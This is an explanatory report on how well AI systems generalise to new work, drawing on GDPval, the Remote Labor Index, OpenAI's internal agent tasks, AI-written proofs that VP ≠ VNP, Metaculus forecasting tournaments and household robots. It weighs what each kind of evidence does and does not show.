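OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers professional work more broadly. It has 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and film editing. People with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work, and the average task takes an expert about seven hours. A model receives a request and any files it needs, then produces a document, spreadsheet or presentation. Other experts in the same occupation compare the result with a professional's without knowing which is which.

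The best model when the test launched, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in 48% of comparisons. OpenAI later reported 71% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. The requests were new to the models, but often called for familiar kinds of documents, because pretraining data contain many reports, contracts and lesson plans. Each task also ends after one response, so the test doesn't measure how well a model finds out what a client wants or revises its work.

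The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI took the opposite approach a month later with their Remote Labor Index. They collected 240 projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and game design. The projects cost $633 and took 29 hours on average, though half took under 12 hours. Each agent received the same brief and files as the freelancer. Human graders then judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

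The best agent in October 2025 passed on 2.5% of projects. This result is over a year old and does not show what today's agents can do. That same autumn, a model of the same generation scored 48% on GDPval. The two scores measure different things, but a difference that large shows how much the choice of tasks can affect the score.

The freelance projects were longer and combined more kinds of work. An agent might have to model a building in 3D to match a floor plan, then render a video of it. Graders found poor quality in 46% of failures, incomplete work in 36%, and faulty or unusable files in 18%. The agents did best on jobs such as making logos, editing audio and writing reports, which they could mostly do in a few steps with a familiar tool. They had trouble where they could not easily see or hear what they had made.

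### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Company records can show how agents do on tasks that nobody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, covers work that its researchers gave to agents. In October, agents working without help completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code that serves models to users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) calls this coding work complex inference coding, where inference means running a trained model.

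These figures are more realistic than a benchmark but less controlled. OpenAI explained its methods in an earlier report, *Research acceleration*, in September. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and how long a person would have needed, and OpenAI left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. The researchers also chose which tasks to delegate. Success would rise even with the same model if they learned which tasks suited agents, and would fall if growing trust led them to delegate harder ones. The doubling since March therefore doesn't measure model improvement alone.

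In the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the tasks that AI systems completed successfully and that would take a person four to eight hours.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) used OpenAI's data to challenge forecasts based on METR's trend. Naam converted models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into METR-style time horizons and compared these with the length of tasks the same models could handle inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

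Part of that difference comes from how METR times people. Kwa and colleagues paid outside programmers to fix problems in METR's own code. The programmers first had to learn how the code worked, and they took 5 to 18 times as long as the employees who maintained it. METR's horizons are mostly based on the times of people who are similarly new to the work, while a company's estimates are presumably of how long its own staff take. A job that takes an employee one hour might therefore count as ten hours in METR's measurements. This would explain much of a 33-fold difference, though probably not all of it. Naam is right that nobody should read a 16-hour horizon as the ability to replace an employee for two days.

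### Familiarity, checking or missing context

Three things could explain why systems do better at some kinds of work than others. The systems may have practised some kinds more. Some kinds may be easier to check, so developers can train on them and agents can correct their own mistakes. Or the agents may lack information that an experienced employee has.

Ease of checking explains well why AI has advanced so fast in mathematics and programming, but difficulty of checking is a weaker explanation for why agents fail at 75% of OpenAI's serving tasks. Engineers can measure whether serving code gives the right output and how fast it runs, although a realistic test may need scarce hardware and real traffic. Difficulty of checking seems to better explain poor results in designing evaluations, because it is much harder to check whether an evaluation is useful.

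Explaining failures by simple unfamiliarity has a similar problem. OpenAI's staff report that agents are excellent at troubleshooting the company's internal research systems. Attendance has fallen at several teams' sessions for helping colleagues with this, and one team has stopped holding them. Little about those systems can have been in public training data, although OpenAI could have trained its models on its own records. The agents can, however, read the code, the settings and the error messages. Monitoring a training run is similar, since the logs contain the measurements that show a fault.

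Code that serves models may depend more on facts that aren't in the files, such as how much delay customers will tolerate or why engineers abandoned an earlier design. OpenAI has not published enough detail to confirm this, but GDPval includes a direct test of missing context. GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened the requests so that it had to work out more for itself, such as where to find the data and how to present the results.

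But on the freelance projects, the agents had everything the freelancers had, so missing information cannot explain their low success rate. Missing context is probably the best explanation for why agents do worse inside companies than on benchmarks, while a lack of practice at hard-to-check work is probably the best explanation for differences between subjects. A company could test these explanations by rerunning some of its agents' failed tasks with the relevant documents, some with a reliable automatic test, and some after training the agents on similar jobs.

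### Open mathematical problems

A model cannot have memorised a solution to an unsolved problem. On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from the late 1970s about how hard certain formulas are to calculate. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson described both on a blog that week.

The conjecture concerns two quantities that look almost the same. For a table of numbers with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with n rows and n columns, each is a sum of n! products, one for every way to pick one number from each row without using a column twice. With 20 rows, that is about 2.4 billion billion products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that needs only about n³ operations. The new proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Over ordinary numbers,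 no polynomial number of additions and multiplications, such as n³ or n¹⁰⁰, is enough to calculate it for every n.

Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Reliable checking makes search much more useful. A system with a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a correct proof per attempt has a 95% chance of finding at least one in 3,000 independent attempts. Without a checker, a mathematician would have to find the correct proof among thousands of wrong ones. A system can also check intermediate results, as with the saved blocks of work described earlier. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what the conjecture says.

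The Quantum Insider reports that a system from the startup Physical Superintelligence found a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers, on the third day of a run. Very few office tasks allow a system to fail for days and lose only computing time.

The answer to an open problem is always new, even if the method is known. Quanta Magazine reports that AI-assisted searches in 2026 found elliptic curves of record rank, a measure of how rich a curve's rational solutions are, using a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. A long proof may instead combine known ideas that nobody had put together, which is an extreme case of compositional generalisation. If it has more steps than the worked proofs in training, it is also a case of length generalisation. Whether or not the ideas are new, solving problems that specialists had failed to solve for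 decades is strong evidence that these systems can do more than retrieve solutions.

The successes that companies announce are weaker evidence of how often their models succeed, because companies seldom list the problems their models failed to solve, so outsiders can't calculate a success rate. These successes also carry over less well to work without an equally strict checker, such as a company's strategy or a METR researcher's idea of a useful test, which no program can certify.

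### Forecasting

The answers to forecasting questions cannot be in the training data either. But nobody can check a forecast until the event happens, so a bot can't make many attempts and keep one that is right.

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs regular tournaments for AI bots. In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 questions that would resolve between January and May, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Ten professional forecasters answered 99 of the same questions, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots. It then formed a team from the ten bots that did best on the other questions. For a yes-or-no question, the team's forecast was the median of its members' probabilities.

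Metaculus compares the teams with a logarithmic score. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the professionals gave it 80%, the bots score −29.

| Tournament | Bots' average score against professionals | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| April to June 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
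| January to May 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If all the questions had been yes-or-no, a score of −20 would mean that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. By spring 2026 the difference was about 1%. The professionals still did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

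In the summer comparison (May to August), the professionals led by only 0.26 points per question, Ben Wilson of Metaculus reported in December. This was again a statistical tie, meaning the data cannot show whether the teams differ. If scores vary as much as they did in spring, Metaculus would need around 800 questions to confirm a gap of 1.25 points and about 19,000 to confirm one of 0.26.

The comparison is between teams, and the results for individuals were different. Nine of the ten professionals had a higher total score in spring than any single bot, although some bots had answered fewer questions. The bot that did best on the other questions scored −4.51 against the professional team, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding many weaker bots made the results worse.

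The news was new to the models, but forecasting it often relies on familiar methods. Metaculus instructs its own bots, which receive a summary of recent news, to consider how much time is left and to give extra weight to the possibility that nothing changes. In spring, for the first time, none of these bots reached the top ten. The winner ran several kinds of online research in parallel, including taking screenshots of the pages that would settle a question, and combined repeated forecasts. Search supplied the missing facts, so the test mainly measured whether a system could apply known methods of judgement to new content.

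A forecaster can also rely on other people's predictions. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptionally accurate records. Some questions on that test come from prediction markets, and the forecaster is given the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that 442 forecasters scored worse on these questions than they would have by repeating the price. After correcting for the number tested, none clearly beat the price, including the superforecasters' median. Matching superforecasters on these questions is therefore weak evidence that an AI system can judge a new situation by itself. The Metaculus comparison is better evidence, because the bots could not see the professionals' answers.

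### Robots in new homes

Robots have far less training data than language models, so researchers have had to test generalisation more directly. In April 2025, the company Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 in three homes outside its training data. A wheeled robot with two arms had to do jobs such as putting dishes in a sink or clothes in a basket. The model had been trained on such jobs in about 100 other homes.

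The researchers varied the number of training homes to see how much variety the robot needed. Performance rose steadily with the number of homes, and at about 100 it was close to that of a model that had also trained in the test homes. The robot was doing familiar jobs in new rooms with new objects. It still made mistakes, for example with unfamiliar drawer handles, and the tasks it completed usually took only a few minutes.

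The same company's π0.7, from April 2026, attempted new combinations. TechCrunch reported on a test in which a robot was asked to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer. The researchers found only two relevant recordings in the training data. In one, a different robot pushed an air fryer shut, and in the other, a robot put a plastic bottle inside one. The robot made a passable attempt when given only the command, and it succeeded when a person talked it through the steps. In an early version of the experiment, the success rate was about 5%, and it rose to about 95% after half an hour spent improving the instructions. The robot could evidently perform the movements but needed a person to divide the task into steps.

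In another trial, the model had learned to fold shirts with smaller robots and then had to do it with a pair of industrial arms, for which it had no shirt-folding data. It succeeded about as often as experienced human operators who were folding a shirt with those arms for the first time.
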